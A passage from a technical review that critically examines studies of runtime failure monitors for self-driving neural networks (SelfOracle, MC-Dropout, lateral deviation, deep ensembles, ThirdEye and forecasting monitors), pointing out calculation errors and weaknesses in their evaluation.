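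Lateral deviation reflects the behaviour of the whole car, including the controller and vehicle physics. Small steering errors that cancel out therefore don't affect it, but it responds late because a wrong steering angle has to move the car before the deviation changes.

### Sorting the alarms

The rules combine the image monitor's decision with a second piece of evidence. That evidence can be the known driving conditions, the MC-Dropout variance or the lateral deviation:

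| Classification | Reconstruction error | Known conditions | MC-Dropout variance | Lateral deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely true alarm | Above threshold | Unexpected | Above threshold | Above threshold |
| Likely false alarm | Above threshold | Nominal | Below threshold | Below threshold |
| Likely missed alarm | Below threshold | Unexpected | Above threshold | Above threshold |
| Likely correct silence | Below threshold | Nominal | Below threshold | Below threshold |

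Only the experimenters can use the column for known conditions, because they choose the simulated weather. A deployed car would have to rely on one of the last two columns.

For the reconstruction error, Stocco and Tonella fit a gamma distribution to nominal values and take the 95th percentile, as in SelfOracle. They set the variance threshold in the same way. They chose the threshold for lateral deviation by hand, after looking at the widths of the car and the roads. The article gives these values for one of its autoencoders:

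| Track | Reconstruction error | MC-Dropout variance | Lateral deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake | 318 | 1.04 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.5 m |
| Jungle | 326 | 1.04 × 10⁻² | 0.5 m |
| Mountain | 253 | 4.78 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.5 m |

The variance threshold for Lake is probably a misprint. It corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3 × 10⁻⁸, which is roughly the rounding error of the numbers neural networks usually compute with. It also has the same leading digits as the threshold for Jungle.

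The workshop paper has a different problem with its variance threshold. Stocco and Tonella took the value 0.00328 from Michelmore and colleagues, who used it as the model precision τ, not as a threshold. Michelmore and colleagues' variance formula adds the constant 1/τ, about 305, to every result, so no frame's variance could fall below 0.00328. Nearly all of Stocco and Tonella's frames did fall below it, so they presumably left the constant out, but then the number has no particular meaning as a threshold.

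The *distribution drift detector* applies the rules. It puts frames with likely false alarms into a buffer of novel data, and frames with a high variance or deviation into an anomaly buffer for later evaluation. When the novel buffer is full or a time limit has passed, the software retrains the autoencoder, computes a new threshold and replaces the old monitor. A small buffer lets the monitor adapt quickly, but the frequent retraining uses more computing time. If the car fails repeatedly, Stocco and Tonella would take it out of service and retrain the driving network on labelled data.

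This detector classifies one frame at a time and, despite its name, does not test for drift. Frames from a moment of glare can therefore enter the novel buffer just as frames from the first day of winter can. Brief events have less effect only because they contribute fewer frames.

### Rebalancing and weighted retraining

Retraining can cause *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network learns new data but loses earlier abilities. An autoencoder retrained mostly on rare bends may start to reconstruct ordinary road poorly and raise alarms there. Stocco and Tonella compare two methods of retraining.

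The workshop paper's method, *rebalancing*, changes how often each image appears in the training set. In the paper's example, the software keeps half of the 2,314 well-copied frames (1,157) and adds two copies of each of the 26 frames with likely false alarms, making a new training set of 1,209 images. Stocco and Tonella object that the set grows quickly when there are many false alarms. Their illustration adds 1,400 and 1,000 to get 3,100, but the correct total is 2,400. That is fewer than the 2,700 frames of the example drive, so it does not show the growth they describe.

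*Weighted retraining*, which they introduced in the article, makes no copies. It gives each image *xᵢ* a weight *wᵢ* in the quantity that training minimises:

$$L_w = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,L(x_i,x_i')$$

Here L is the reconstruction error between the image and its copy *xᵢ′*, and the weight is the error that the autoencoder made on that image. If two images have errors of 100 and 400, the second contributes four times as much as the first to an ordinary sum and sixteen times as much to the weighted one. Retraining therefore emphasizes badly copied images but still uses the others. The weights come from the autoencoder, even though Stocco and Tonella call the method "confidence-driven". The variance or the car's lateral deviation only helps decide which alarms are likely false.

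### Recognising false alarms in sunshine

The workshop experiment used one track, Lake, with the car limited to 15 mph. On a sunny drive without failures, SelfOracle's variational autoencoder raised 65 false alarms. Stocco and Tonella found that the MC-Dropout variance was below its threshold in 64 of them (98 per cent), while lateral deviation was below its threshold in only 30 (46 per cent). In light rain, the autoencoder raised 143 alarms. The variance rule classed 134 of these as false, and the deviation rule classed 65 as false.

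For the article they used all three tracks of the simulator and trained a separate copy of the driving network DAVE-2 for each. They also trained eight versions of the autoencoder, which compressed an image to 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers and used one of two training objectives. On each track the car then drove in sunshine without failing, so every alarm was false. These are the counts, averaged over the eight autoencoders, with the percentages recalculated from them:

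| Track | False alarms | Recognised by MC-Dropout | Recognised by lateral deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake | 145 | 132 (91%) | 105 (72%) |
| Jungle | 181 | 172 (95%) | 180 (99%) |
| Mountain | 125 | 111 (89%) | 125 (100%) |
| All tracks | 451 | 416 (92%) | 409 (91%) |

The article gives 84 per cent for lateral deviation on Lake, but its own counts, 105 of 145, give 72 per cent. The percentages in that column are too high for all eight autoencoders, by about 10 points for seven of them and by 20 points for the other. The overall figure of 91 per cent is correct. Lateral deviation was therefore clearly weaker than MC-Dropout on Lake, as it had been in the workshop test, and slightly stronger on the other two tracks.

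Stocco and Tonella's explanation for Lake is plausible. The track's long bends are hard to approximate with waypoints, and DAVE-2 can drive some way from the reference path there without getting into trouble. Their explanations for the other tracks contradict their own rules. On Mountain, lateral deviation recognised all 125 false alarms, which it can do only when the car is close to the ideal path. The car therefore cannot have strayed far in any of them, yet they write that it did in the 14 frames that MC-Dropout missed and lateral deviation captured correctly. On Jungle, MC-Dropout missed nine false alarms because the variance was too high, so it did report a drop in confidence while the car was driving safely. They write that it failed to report one.

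### Why 92 per cent is not evidence of accuracy

Stocco and Tonella conclude from these results that both metrics can serve as "accurate in-field drift detectors". The sunny drives cannot support this conclusion because they contained no true alarms, so a component that declared every alarm false would have scored 100 per cent on them.

The variance threshold allows a more precise check, which neither paper makes. The threshold is the 95th percentile of nominal variances, so about 95 per cent of nominal frames fall below it. If the variance carried no information about whether an alarm is false, it would also fall below the threshold in about 95 per cent of the false alarms, or 428 of 451. MC-Dropout recognised 416, slightly fewer than expected by chance.

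A score of 92 per cent was to be expected whether or not MC-Dropout works, so it does not show that the metric is useful or useless. The small shortfall may mean that images which are hard for the autoencoder are also slightly harder for the driving network, but neighbouring frames are so similar that a difference of 12 could easily be chance.

Lateral deviation has the same problem, but it is harder to quantify because neither paper reports what share of all sunny frames fell below the threshold. The 100 per cent on Mountain may mean only that the car never strayed more than 1.5 metres from its path on that drive. Likewise, the low figure for Lake does not prove that lateral deviation would be bad at detecting danger.

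Judging either metric also requires its pass rate before failures, which is the share of true alarms that it wrongly clears as false. For example, a metric might check 1,000 alarms, of which 100 precede a failure, and clear 92 per cent of the 900 false ones. If it also clears 92 per cent of the true ones, 92 of the 920 cleared alarms precede a failure. That is 10 per cent, the same share as before the check, so the metric is worthless. If it clears only 10 per cent of the true ones, the share falls to 10 in 838, or about 1 per cent, and the metric is very useful.

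Neither paper gives this pass rate. Stocco and Tonella report how many failures in rain the autoencoder predicted, but not how often the variance or the lateral deviation was high in the frames before those failures. Their extended simulator computes both metrics during a drive, so they could have measured this rate.

Some outside evidence on MC-Dropout is discouraging for this version of the metric. Michelmore and colleagues worked in the same simulator with a similar network. They drew the predicted steering angle onto 200 images and marked it unsafe if a straight line in that direction left the road. The variance separated unsafe from safe angles with an AUROC of only 0.64, which they describe as a slight improvement on guessing. With a second network, which chose among 200 small ranges of angle, they could compute *mutual information*, a different measure of disagreement between passes,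 which reached 0.77. Stocco and Tonella cite the study as earlier support for MC-Dropout but use the variance. Grewal and colleagues later tested MC-Dropout directly as a failure predictor.

Lateral deviation predictably fails to signal some impending failures. A car about to miss a sharp bend may be exactly on its ideal path until the bend begins. An alarm two seconds earlier would be correct and useful, but the rule would class it as a likely false alarm and add the image to the retraining buffer.

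### Alarms and forgetting after retraining

Stocco and Tonella retrained each autoencoder and let the car drive again in sunshine. They also tested the monitors in rain that increased from 100 to 10,000 simulated drops a second, until the car failed. These results are per-track averages for weighted retraining with the shortest and longest codes. The plain objective minimises reconstruction error alone, while the variational one also keeps the codes of similar images close together.

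| Autoencoder | False alarms before | After, with MC-Dropout | After, with lateral deviation | Recall in rain before | After, with MC-Dropout | After, with lateral deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 numbers, plain | 156 | 63 | 60 | 66% | 67% | 72% |
| 2 numbers, variational | 143 | 72 | 58 | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 16 numbers, plain | 154 | 16 | 8 | 88% | 95% | 95% |
| 16 numbers, variational | 149 | 11 | 3 | 73% | 91% | 91% |

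The top row shows SelfOracle's original autoencoder. Retraining was clearly more effective with longer codes, probably because two numbers are too few to describe how scenes differ. The choice of confidence metric mattered less, and Stocco and Tonella found no statistically significant difference between the two metrics in predicting failures.

Rebalancing removed fewer alarms on average. In the worst case, rebalancing with MC-Dropout raised false alarms from 91 to 114 on the Mountain track, for an autoencoder that compresses each image to two numbers. Forgetting is the likely reason. Stocco and Tonella show a stretch of about 200 frames from one Lake drive that the autoencoder reconstructed well before rebalancing but that raised false alarms afterwards. Weighted retraining disturbed the old frames less.

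They measure forgetting as the average change in reconstruction error over the set S of frames that were below the threshold before retraining:

$$\overline{CF} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\bigl|\,\lVert x-x'\rVert-\lVert x-x''\rVert\,\bigr|$$

Here *x′* is the copy before retraining and *x″* the copy afterwards. For the 16-number variational autoencoder with MC-Dropout, the value was 38 after rebalancing and 32 after weighted retraining. Averaged over tracks, weighted retraining gave the lower value for every autoencoder and both metrics. Because the formula takes an absolute value, it counts improvement as "forgetting" too. A frame whose error falls from 200 to 150 adds as much as one whose error rises from 200 to 250. The measure therefore shows how much the autoencoder changed but not whether it got worse.

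The large drop in false alarms needs a more serious qualification, because the threshold largely determines how many frames raise an alarm. It permits a 5 per cent alarm rate by design, and in the workshop test the rate in sunshine was 5.12 per cent before retraining. Stocco and Tonella blame the false alarms on rare scenes in the training data, though such scenes may well determine only which frames raise an alarm.

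The alarm counts after retraining use the old threshold. Training on frames from the same track in the same weather lowers the errors there, so fewer frames reach that threshold. But the framework is supposed to compute a new threshold after each retraining, for the same accepted false alarm rate. At a 5 per cent setting, this would bring alarms in sunshine back to about 5 per cent. It would be fairer to hold the false alarm rate fixed and compare how many failures the monitor catches before and after retraining.

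The experiment also lacks a control for the confidence metrics. Both metrics accepted more than 90 per cent of the false alarms in sunny conditions, so using them to choose frames was almost the same as taking every frame that raised an alarm. Stocco and Tonella did not retrain an autoencoder on all of those frames, or on a random selection, so the metrics may have contributed little or nothing to the improvement. The extra training alone could explain part of it, because they first trained each autoencoder on images from a single lap.

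### Predicting failures three seconds ahead

The results in rain are the best evidence that retraining improved the monitor, because recall rose while false alarms fell at the same threshold. A general fall in reconstruction errors would have reduced both recall and false alarms. The monitor raises an alarm when the average error over one second exceeds the threshold, and an alarm counts as correct if it comes within the three seconds before a failure. At 30 mph the car covers about 40 metres in three seconds. Results were similar for windows of one to three seconds before a failure and worse beyond four.

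Weighted retraining raised the recall of the 16-number variational autoencoder with MC-Dropout from 59 to 84 per cent on the Jungle track and from 61 to 90 per cent on the Mountain track. On the Lake track, the monitor had already predicted every failure before retraining.

These percentages are based on few failures, and the figures before and after retraining may not be comparable because they seem to come from different sets of failures. On Jungle, the recall of every retrained monitor is a multiple of 4 per cent, which fits 25 failures, while the values for the original monitors fit 22. Stocco and Tonella also report that the AUROC for this autoencoder rose from 0.84 to 0.95, and they describe the measure as independent of the threshold. But wherever precision is 100 per cent in their results, the AUROC equals the average of recall and 1. For example, a recall of 84 per cent goes with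 an AUROC of 0.92. Using "alarm" and "no alarm" decisions at a single threshold gives this same result, so the AUROC adds no independent evidence.

A further weakness is that Stocco and Tonella measured failures on rainy drives but false alarms on sunny ones, so an alarm in rain that the car handled well did not count against the monitor. A simple rain sensor could have scored perfectly on this test by sounding an alarm throughout every shower. The original SelfOracle test was stricter in this respect because it included harmless windows in bad weather.

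The article also did not test adaptation to drift, because Stocco and Tonella retrained only on frames from sunny drives. The workshop paper did test it, on one track in light rain. Retraining reduced false alarms from 143 to 13, and the false-alarm rate from 13.48 to 1.05 per cent. The important question is whether a monitor retrained to accept light rain will still raise an alarm in heavy rain. The monitor detected both failures that occurred in that test, before and after retraining, which is encouraging, but two failures are far too few to answer the question.

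Rain was the only unseen condition in either paper. Stocco and Tonella expect similar results for snow and fog because these also disturb the camera image, but they left those tests for future work. Both papers use a single simulator and a single type of driving network.

### Computing time and the need for a known path

MC-Dropout multiplies the driving network's work by 128, although a graphics processor can run the passes in parallel. In the workshop test, Stocco and Tonella saw driving quality suffer above 15 mph. In the article, they saw no such harm with 128 passes, but larger numbers of passes did affect the driving. Neither paper gives timings. Michelmore and colleagues' system kept up with the simulator on an ordinary desktop computer, but the simulator sent only about six frames a second.

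Fewer passes would take less computation but give a less precise estimate of the variance. If the angles roughly follow a normal distribution, the estimate has a relative error of about √(2/(T−1)) for T passes, which is 13 per cent for 128 passes and 47 per cent for ten. According to Stocco and Tonella, Gal and Ghahramani suggest that ten passes may be enough. With ten, however, many frames near the threshold would fall on the wrong side of it by chance.

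Lateral deviation takes almost no computing time, but measuring it requires knowing where the car should be. The simulator provides the waypoints and the car's exact position. A real car would need a detailed map with precise positioning, or a second system that finds the lane. Stocco and Tonella think that computer vision, dedicated sensors or future smart roads could supply this. But if the second system also relies on a camera, rain that causes errors in the driving network may cause errors in it too, and it could report a small deviation just when the car is leaving its lane. The middle of the lane is also not always the right position, for instance when a car has to pass a cyclist.

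Stocco and Tonella recommend lateral deviation for lane keeping when an accurate path is available, but elsewhere in the article they name MC-Dropout with the 16-number variational autoencoder as their best configuration. Their measurements give little reason to prefer either, since both had the same recall, and one raised 3 false alarms per track in sunny conditions while the other raised 11.

### Learning from an overconfident car

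The method can also make the monitor worse without any visible sign. Suppose the driving network was not trained on fog but produces nearly the same steering angle on all 128 passes. The autoencoder reconstructs the foggy image poorly, and the monitor raises an alarm. Because the variance is low, the drift detector classifies the alarm as false and stores the image for retraining. After retraining, the autoencoder reconstructs foggy images well, so the monitor raises no alarm when the fog thickens and the car misses a bend.

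An image monitor is useful partly because it does not share the driving network's mistakes. Retraining the monitor on the network's own confidence makes it less independent in exactly the cases where the network is wrong but its variance is low. Lateral deviation has less of this problem because it measures what the car did, but a car can also get through dangerous conditions several times by luck.

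Stocco and Tonella recognise this danger and call for further study. They say it did not arise in their experiments, since the monitor still detected most failures after retraining. But it could hardly have arisen there, because all the retraining images came from sunny drives on which the car did not fail.

In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) avoid the problem by retraining a monitor on its mistakes in simulation. The monitor uses signals from a driving system's perception, prediction, planning and control parts to estimate the risk of a collision within three seconds. The researchers search in a simulator for scenarios in which the monitor raises a false alarm or misses a collision, then retrain it on the results. They identify these mistakes by whether a collision occurs, regardless of the system's uncertainty.

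With the same simulation budget, this search gave better results than other ways of choosing scenarios. On dangerous scenarios that the monitor had previously missed, it raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by up to 9.7 points over the best alternative. However, Cheng and colleagues' method needs a simulator that can reproduce the relevant dangers and record every collision, whereas Stocco and Tonella's method can learn from unlabelled images of ordinary driving.

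## Ensembles, dropout, attention maps and autoencoders on the same failures

Grewal and colleagues compared SelfOracle, MC-Dropout, deep ensembles and ThirdEye, a monitor based on attention maps, on the same recorded drives. This addressed two gaps in earlier work. Stocco and Tonella had not measured how often the MC-Dropout variance rises before a failure, and the original SelfOracle test included no metric from inside the driving network.

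### Deep ensembles: disagreement between separately trained networks

A deep ensemble consists of N networks with the same design and the same training data. Each starts from different random weights and sees the images in a different order, so training produces N somewhat different networks. The ensemble's prediction for an image *x* is an equal mixture of their predictions:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} p(y \mid x, \omega_n)$$

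Here ωₙ stands for the weights of network *n*. DAVE-2, the driving network in this comparison, outputs only one steering angle per image, so the mixture reduces to the mean and variance of the N angles. These are calculated as for MC-Dropout, but over networks instead of passes.

An ensemble also uses the variance of the predictions as the uncertainty, but its predictions vary because the networks are trained separately, whereas dropout varies the units used in each pass through one network. At a dropout rate of 5 per cent, two passes share most of their units and probably most of their mistakes. Separately trained networks agree where they learned the same thing from the training images and are less likely to agree elsewhere. The variance can still be low on a dangerous image if all N networks learned the same mistake from their shared data.

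Grewal and colleagues trained 138 networks and combined them into 30 ensembles of 2 to 120 members. They also tried 63 versions of MC-Dropout, combining seven dropout rates with nine pass counts.

### ThirdEye: which pixels affect the steering

Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022), in *ThirdEye*, proposed a white-box metric that needs no retraining. It starts from an attention map, an image that shows how strongly each pixel affects the steering angle. If *f* is the driving network, the map is the derivative of its output with respect to the input image. This derivative can change sharply between almost identical images, so a method called SmoothGrad averages it over *n* noisy copies:

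$$\hat h(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}(x+\varepsilon_i)$$

The εᵢ are random noise, and ThirdEye uses 20 copies. In normal driving, the attention map should highlight the edges of the road. Before a failure, the highlights may spread to the trees or the sky.

A monitor needs a single number, so Stocco and colleagues tried three ways to get one from the attention map: averaging the map over all pixels, measuring how much it changes from frame to frame, and using the reconstruction error of an autoencoder trained on maps from normal drives.

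Stocco and colleagues expected average attention to fall when the car drives badly, yet ThirdEye raises an alarm when the average is high. It still caught 89 per cent of the failures in their test. The printed formula for the frame-to-frame score adds up signed differences, which gives only the change in average attention. If attention moved from the road to the trees without changing in total, this score would be zero. Stocco and colleagues plot only positive scores, so the software presumably uses absolute differences.

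### 265 failures and the F3 score

Grewal and colleagues reused laps that the ThirdEye team had recorded in the Udacity simulator. They fall into three groups:

- 21 laps in extreme conditions, with darkness, rain, snow or fog and strongly altered light
- 30 laps in moderate rain, snow or fog, each at ten intensities, without the altered light
- 20 sunny laps driven by deliberately faulty versions of DAVE-2

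The tool DeepCrime had created the faulty networks by imitating common development errors, such as wrong labels in the training data or an unsuitable learning rate. The ThirdEye team had discarded versions that always failed. In the 2024 comparison, the three groups contained 265 failures, and in each one the vehicle left the road.

The monitor compares the highest score in each one-second window with a threshold. The threshold comes from a gamma distribution fitted to scores from sunny laps, as in SelfOracle, with accepted false alarm rates from 5 to 0.001 per cent. Grewal and colleagues checked whether the monitor raised an alarm one, two or three seconds before each failure. At 30 mph, three seconds' warning should be enough to prevent the failure.

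They combined precision P and recall R into one number, the F3 score:

$$F_3 = \frac{10\,P\,R}{9P+R} = \frac{10\,TP}{10\,TP+9\,FN+FP}$$

TP is the number of failures that the monitor predicts, FN the number it misses, and FP the number of false alarms. The second form shows that one missed failure counts as much as nine false alarms. If there are 100 failures, a monitor that predicts 90 of them and raises 10 false alarms scores 90 per cent, while one that predicts 99 and raises 90 false alarms scores 91 per cent.

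Grewal and colleagues weight recall this way because a missed failure can cause a crash, while a false alarm mostly annoys the driver. But the nine-to-one ratio is a convention, and drivers who get too many false alarms may start to ignore the real ones. Like precision, F3 depends on how rare failures are in the test.

### Ensembles had the best scores

The table gives averages over the three groups of laps, in per cent. The numbers after "ensemble" and "MC-Dropout" give the number of networks and passes, respectively.

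| Method | F3 | Precision | Recall | F3 at 1 s | F3 at 2 s | F3 at 3 s | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, 50 | 94 | 96 | 94 | 100 | 99 | 84 | 17.7 ms |
| Ensemble, 10 | 92 | 79 | 96 | 96 | 94 | 85 | under 5 ms |
| Ensemble, 5 | 90 | 78 | 94 | 96 | 93 | 80 | 2.5 ms |
| MC-Dropout, 32 | 76 | 37 | 92 | 81 | 79 | 69 | 13.6 ms |
| SelfOracle | 75 | 60 | 79 | 89 | 75 | 61 | 12.8 ms |
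| ThirdEye | 66 | 24 | 88 | 69 | 66 | 62 | see below |

MC-Dropout and SelfOracle have almost the same F3, and Grewal and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two scores. The methods still behave very differently. MC-Dropout predicted more failures than SelfOracle, but nearly two thirds of its alarms were false. The ensembles' advantage over SelfOracle and ThirdEye was statistically significant.

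Doubling the number of passes from 64 to 128, the number Stocco and Tonella had used, raised MC-Dropout's F3 only from 73 to 74. An imprecise estimate of the variance therefore probably did not limit its performance. The ensemble of five networks did far better, even though five predicted angles give a much rougher estimate than 128. This suggests that real differences between the networks matter more than the number of predictions.

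Grewal and colleagues found that in extreme weather, ensembles of five and ten networks both had a precision of 42 per cent, so more than half of their alarms were false. These results do not support the abstract's claim, for small ensembles, that deep ensembles detected most failures "without any false alarms" even with relatively few networks.

### Time and memory

Ensembles can be fast enough for a car, contrary to the common assumption. Grewal and colleagues ran every method on an ordinary desktop processor with 16 threads, without using the graphics card. At 20 frames a second, a monitor has 50 milliseconds per image. The ensemble of five needed 2.5 milliseconds, while MC-Dropout with 128 passes needed 46.9, leaving only 3.1 for the rest of the system.

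ThirdEye took about 105 times as long as deep ensembles. Grewal and colleagues do not give the size of the ensemble in that comparison, but even if it was the fastest one, ThirdEye took about 260 milliseconds per image, or fewer than four images a second. SmoothGrad is slow because it needs the derivative for 20 noisy copies of every image.

The ensemble of 50 used 1.37 gigabytes of memory, MC-Dropout 635 megabytes, ThirdEye 7.3 gigabytes and SelfOracle 27.6 gigabytes. SelfOracle's figure probably reflects how the test software handled its data, because an autoencoder that compresses small images should need far less. Its time of 12.8 milliseconds may be inflated for the same reason.

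DAVE-2 is also a very small network, at about 4.7 megabytes. Running it five times takes little computing power, but a large perception network may already use most of what a car has, so the car could not run five copies. Engineers must also train every copy and retrain them all after each update.

### False alarms counted only in sunshine

The F3 scores by group show where each method does well. The last column gives the false alarm rate each method's threshold was meant to allow.

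| Method | Extreme weather | Moderate weather | Faulty networks | Accepted false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, 50 | 100 | 90 | 93 | 0.1% |
| Ensemble, 10 | 87 | 93 | 95 | 0.1% |
| Ensemble, 5 | 87 | 89 | 93 | 0.1% |
| MC-Dropout, 32 | 71 | 67 | 90 | 1% |
| SelfOracle | 92 | 76 | 57 | 1% |
| ThirdEye | 66 | 47 | 84 | 5% |

Grewal and colleagues counted false alarms only on sunny laps driven by a sound network, apparently the same three laps they used to set the thresholds. If a monitor raised an alarm in light fog that the car handled well, the alarm was not counted as false. A simple weather sensor could therefore have scored perfectly on both weather groups, as in Stocco and Tonella's rain test. The ensemble of 50 did score perfectly in extreme weather.

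Some evidence suggests that the metrics respond to more than weather. In moderate weather, the recall of the ensemble of 50 rose from 70 per cent three seconds before a failure to 100 per cent one second before it. Fog that is present throughout the lap cannot explain this rise, so the variance must also respond to what happens just before the car leaves the road. But SelfOracle's recall also rose, from 62 to 98 per cent, and both may only be reacting to the unusual view from a car that is already near the edge. In extreme weather, the ensembles predicted every failure at all three distances, which is no evidence that they responded to dangerous moments rather than to the weather.

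The thresholds also did not produce the intended false alarm rates. The ensemble of five was set to a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, but its precision and recall on the extreme-weather group imply about 1.4 false alarms for every failure. SelfOracle had about 0.4, although its setting should have allowed ten times as many false alarms as the ensemble's. If both counts come from the same sunny lap, the gamma distribution must fit the ensemble's variances on that lap badly.

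### Faulty networks on a sunny road

The gap between SelfOracle and the ensembles was largest on laps driven by the faulty networks, where SelfOracle's F3 fell to 57 while the ensembles reached 93 to 95. The track and weather were familiar, so an autoencoder was likely to reconstruct the images well. In an example from the ThirdEye article, a faulty network misses a right-hand bend and drives straight off the road. SelfOracle's reconstruction error crosses the threshold only after the car has left the track.

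The uncertainty scores almost certainly did not come from the network that was steering, so these results probably do not support Grewal and colleagues' view that access to the driving network reveals faults inside it. The faulty networks had driven these laps for the ThirdEye study in 2022. For the new comparison, Grewal and colleagues retrained DAVE-2 to obtain the ensembles and the MC-Dropout versions, and kept only networks that could drive several laps without any failure. They do not mention building an ensemble from faulty networks. The scores therefore appear to come from sound networks that processed recordings from a car driven by a different, faulty network.

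If so, the variance cannot have measured the faulty network's uncertainty, because the calculation used nothing from inside that network. The signal must have come from the images, in which the scenery was familiar but the car's position and direction on the road were increasingly unusual. Recall rose accordingly as the car neared the edge, from 81 per cent at three seconds to 96 at two and 100 at one for the ensemble of five, and from 41 to 49 to 82 for SelfOracle. The ensemble detected failures much earlier, probably because a steering network depends mainly on the shape of the road, while an autoencoder has to reproduce the whole picture.

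This result is still useful because it suggests that a good monitor should learn the same task as the monitored model, but it provides little evidence about the value of access to that model's internals. An ensemble used in this way needs only the training data and a suitable network design, so it could monitor a sealed product from another supplier.

For that purpose, the difference between the sound networks' mean angle and the faulty network's angle is a more obvious metric than the variance. Suppose that, as the car approaches a right-hand bend, five sound networks give angles of 11, 12, 12, 12 and 13 degrees, while the faulty network gives 0. The variance of the five is only 0.4 because their angles are close together, but their mean differs from the faulty network's angle by 12 degrees. This difference is available before the car has begun to drift. Grewal and colleagues did not test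 it.

The same problem affects the weather laps, though less severely, because the network that drove them was sound and had similar training data. An ensemble steering by its mean angle might have stayed on the road in some places where the recorded car left it, and failed in others. A proper test would let each ensemble drive and check whether its variance rises before its own failures.

ThirdEye is the only method known to have used data from the faulty networks, since Stocco and colleagues computed attention maps from all 20. In the 2024 comparison, its recall on these laps was 99 per cent at one second and 91 per cent at three. But the threshold came from a sound network, and a faulty one may produce unusual attention maps all the time. The monitor could then raise an alarm for the whole lap, including the parts the car drives well. Neither study counted alarms in those parts. A permanent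 alarm would be a reason not to install the network, but it would not predict a particular failure.

### Choosing the best settings afterwards

Each method's scores are for the threshold that gave it the best F3 on the test failures. Engineers have to set the threshold for a real car before any such failures exist, so all the scores are somewhat optimistic. This matters less for the ensembles, which did well at all five settings, than for MC-Dropout, which got worse when the accepted false alarm rate was below 1 per cent.

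The selection of versions also favoured the new methods. Grewal and colleagues picked the best three of 63 MC-Dropout versions and the best three of 30 ensembles, but for SelfOracle and ThirdEye they tested only the version of each that had done best in earlier work. This could easily explain MC-Dropout's one-point lead over SelfOracle, but is less likely to explain the ensembles' lead of 15 points or more.

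F3 scores depend heavily on the details of the evaluation. In the 2022 study, ThirdEye scored 85 and SelfOracle 57. Two years later, Grewal and colleagues got 66 for ThirdEye and 75 for SelfOracle on the same laps. In extreme weather alone, SelfOracle rose from 33 to 92. The 2022 study used windows of a fixed number of frames, although the computers that recorded the laps ran at different frame rates, and only the 5 per cent threshold. Grewal and colleagues calculated the windows from the actual frame rate, which is more sensible. Still, changes in the evaluation moved both overall scores by almost 20 points, more than the gap between the ensemble of five and MC-Dropout.

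### Forecasting the car's position

All four methods compare a score with a threshold and assume that a high score means danger. A different approach is to forecast the quantity that defines the failure. Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, did this for lateral deviation. They define a safety metric that becomes zero or positive when the car is at least 5 metres from the centre line:

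$$y_t = |\mathrm{CTE}_t| - 5\ \mathrm{m}$$

Their monitor uses a neural network to forecast *y* for each of the next three seconds from the deviation and steering angles of the last three seconds and the type and intensity of the weather. It raises an alarm if the highest forecast is zero or higher. If a car is 3.8 metres from the line and moving outwards at half a metre a second, a good forecast puts it at 5.3 metres after three seconds and triggers an alarm. A simple 5-metre limit on the current deviation would not yet have triggered one. Forecasting addresses the main weakness of lateral deviation, which is that it responds late.

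The network forecasts a probability distribution, and the engineers decide how cautious to be. They can use the median, which the true value should exceed half the time, or a high quantile, which it should rarely exceed. Sharifi and colleagues tested this on the ThirdEye laps in moderate weather, plus one clear lap, with these results for the best of four forecasting networks:

| Forecast used for the alarm | Precision | Recall | F3 |
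|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 88% | 63% | 65 |
| 95% quantile | 71% | 92% | 89 |
| 99.5% quantile | 61% | 98.5% | 93 |

A forecast took about 2 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics processor. The monitor does not need the driving network's internals or training data, so it is a strictly black-box method.

The F3 of 93 is not comparable with the ensembles' scores, although it is similar. Sharifi and colleagues judged every moment of the test recordings, including harmless ones in bad weather, which is stricter than counting false alarms only in sunshine. But they trained their forecaster on recorded violations, whereas the other monitors were trained only on normal driving. They also trained it on the earlier part of each recording and tested it on the last fifth, so the training and test data came from the same drives in the same weather. The experiment therefore does not show how well the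 forecaster would work in new weather, which is the main concern with drift.

Sharifi and colleagues also applied the method to a simulated aircraft that uses a camera to steer while taxiing along a runway. At the 99.5 per cent quantile, the monitor predicted practically all violations of a 5-metre limit, with a precision of 92 per cent. Some of these predictions were probably easy, because in many runs the aircraft mistook a parallel line more than 5 metres away for the centre line and kept following it, so a violation that had already begun continued. Precision was only 31 per cent for a limit on the aircraft's heading, which the aircraft violated less often. The study compared four neural forecasters with one another but not with a simple extrapolation of the current movement, which would have shown how much the networks add.

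Forecasts can include their own uncertainty estimates. In *Temporal Multimodal Probabilistic Transformers for Safety Monitoring in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Ahmed, Roza and Mata (2025) combined forecasts of lane deviation with deep ensembles and tested 24 versions in CARLA, another driving simulator. Without a separate calibration step, the forecasts were sharper but overconfident when wrong. Ensembles made the forecasts more robust but took significantly more computing time.

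*Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri, Lambertenghi et al., 2025) uses forecasts before deployment. Its tool, Foresee, searches simulated drives that ended without a collision for near misses, where the predicted path of the car comes close to that of another vehicle or a pedestrian. It then reruns a short scene around each near miss with a slight change, such as replacing the other car with a faster model. This exposed 38 per cent more failures than choosing the scenes with SelfOracle. The comparison tests how well each method selects scenes to search for failures, so it does not show that Foresee would warn a driver in time. Foresee's forecasts also use the positions and movements of all nearby road users, which the simulator records exactly but a real car has to estimate with its own perception system.

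## Statistical tests on a classifier's outputs, from image benchmarks to chest X-rays

The monitors for driving networks assess one frame, or a few seconds of frames, at a time. That suits a car that may leave the road within three seconds, but drift is a change across a whole stream of data. If a hospital begins to treat older patients, each X-ray may still look ordinary on its own. Engineers can detect such a change by comparing a classifier's outputs on a recent batch of images with its outputs on a reference batch, a method called *black-box shift detection*.

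### Comparing two batches of outputs

Engineers first run the classifier on reference images held back from training, because it tends to be more confident on the training images themselves. They store the softmax probabilities and later do the same for a batch of images from the field. For one class, let F_ref(z) be the share of reference images with a probability of at most *z*, and F_field(z) the same share in the field batch. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the two:

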